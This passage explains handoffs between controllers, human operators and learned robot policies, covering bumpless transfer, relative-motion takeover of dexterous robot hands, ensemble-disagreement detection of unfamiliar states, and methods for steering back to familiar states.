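Even a well-prepared receiver can do damage with its first command. Control engineers call the usual remedy *bumpless transfer*. Many controllers calculate their command as

$$\text{command} = K \times \text{current error} + \text{memory},$$

where $K$ is a fixed number and the memory is the running sum of past errors. Suppose a heating valve is 60% open, the room is 5 degrees too cold, and $K$ is 2% per degree. A controller that takes over with an empty memory would set the valve to 10%, and the room would get colder still. If its memory starts at 50% instead, its first command is $2 \times 5 + 50 = 60\%$, and the valve does not move. The controller then adjusts the opening from there.

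Bumpless transfer is routine in industrial plants and better prepares the receiver with almost no extra effort. But it also preserves the sender's mistakes. If 60% was the wrong setting, the new controller starts there too and needs time to correct it.

An engineer can't set a person's memory to the right value, but the equipment between the person and the machine can do something similar. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied robots with two human-like hands, each with 21 independent movements. An operator wearing sensor gloves takes over when the robot is about to fail. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, copying the operator's hand directly makes the robot let go.

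Their method instead copies the operator's movements since the takeover. If the takeover happens at time $t_0$, a robot fingertip's target is roughly

$$x_{\text{robot}}(t) = x_{\text{robot}}(t_0) + \left[x_{\text{operator}}(t) - x_{\text{operator}}(t_0)\right].$$

At the moment of takeover, the bracketed term is zero, so the robot's hand stays where it is. Other rules help the thumb and fingers pinch and keep parts of the hand from colliding.

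When the robot was holding a small bread clip, this reduced the jump in the command at takeover by 99.8%. It kept the grip stable in nearly all trials, while direct copying often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger.

A separate test measured how well operators worked after a takeover. In ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, they averaged 42.8 seconds with one failed grasp in total, compared with 52.9 seconds and eight failed grasps with direct copying. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten with direct copying. Li and colleagues explain that the robot's fingers no longer match the operator's exactly, so the operator sometimes has to adapt. The method avoids a jump at the start but may require some recalibration afterwards. Only two operators took part, both in a laboratory.

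Smooth takeovers also provided useful training data. One hour of corrections improved the robot's policy more than one hour of ordinary demonstrations, with scores averaging 19% higher across three tasks. The best results generally came when the policy stayed in control and the operator added small corrections. Li and colleagues caution that corrections can include clumsy or panicked movements, which the policy may also learn.

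### Going back to familiar states

In the studies by Kelly and colleagues and by Ingelhag and colleagues, the person's correction also prepares for the next handoff. The person steers back to a state like those the policy was trained on before returning control. This reduces the part of the handoff penalty that comes from the inherited state, even if the policy has learned nothing new.

In the earlier 100-step example, the receiver took over with 50 steps left and started in an unfamiliar state in 20% of handoffs, and the average cost was 11.0. Suppose a helper can bring the receiver back to a familiar state in ten steps, each with a cost of 1. The cost of an unfamiliar start then falls from 50 to about 10.8, and the overall average falls to 3.2. If the helper succeeds only half the time, the overall average still falls to 7.1.

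A helper, or a program that calls one, needs a way to detect unfamiliar states. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and measured how much their commands differed. They set a threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of the person's takeovers. In simulation, they then started the trained policy close to parked cars, from similar positions where disagreement was above or below the threshold. Starts above it led to 7.5 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.6 for starts below it. The policy, road and speed range were the same, so most of the difference came from the starting state.

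A receiver can also learn to return to familiar states by itself, but this can interfere with the task. In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that had learned to move within a marked area. A simulated user controlled the robot's movement along one axis and tried to guide it to a point outside the area, while the policy controlled the other axis. A policy that had learned to return to the area as quickly as possible stopped the user from reaching the point. A policy without that training moved erratically outside the area and reached both the point and the final goal only about half the time.

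Their own method leaves the robot where it is and changes what the policy receives as input. When the robot is in an unfamiliar state, the program finds the most similar state from earlier runs, and the policy acts as if the robot were in that state. In the simulation, this let the user reach every goal. Sheidlower and colleagues also had 18 people use a real robot arm to water flowers. The arm had learned to carry a cup without spilling, and the person tilted the cup while the arm moved. People did the task better with this method, and the robot behaved more as they expected.

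This works when the unfamiliar feature does not affect what the policy should do in its part of the task. The arm can follow its usual path whether or not the cup is tilted, but a car sliding towards a guardrail should not steer as if it were in the middle of its lane.

Sometimes an agent can't return to an earlier state, as when it has already made a payment. Kelly and colleagues point out that a car can be on clear road and still be unable to avoid a collision. Steering back can then waste the little time needed for a safe stop. On the exit ramp in 2022, the last state from which the driver could have continued normally was probably well before the bend, while there was still room to brake.
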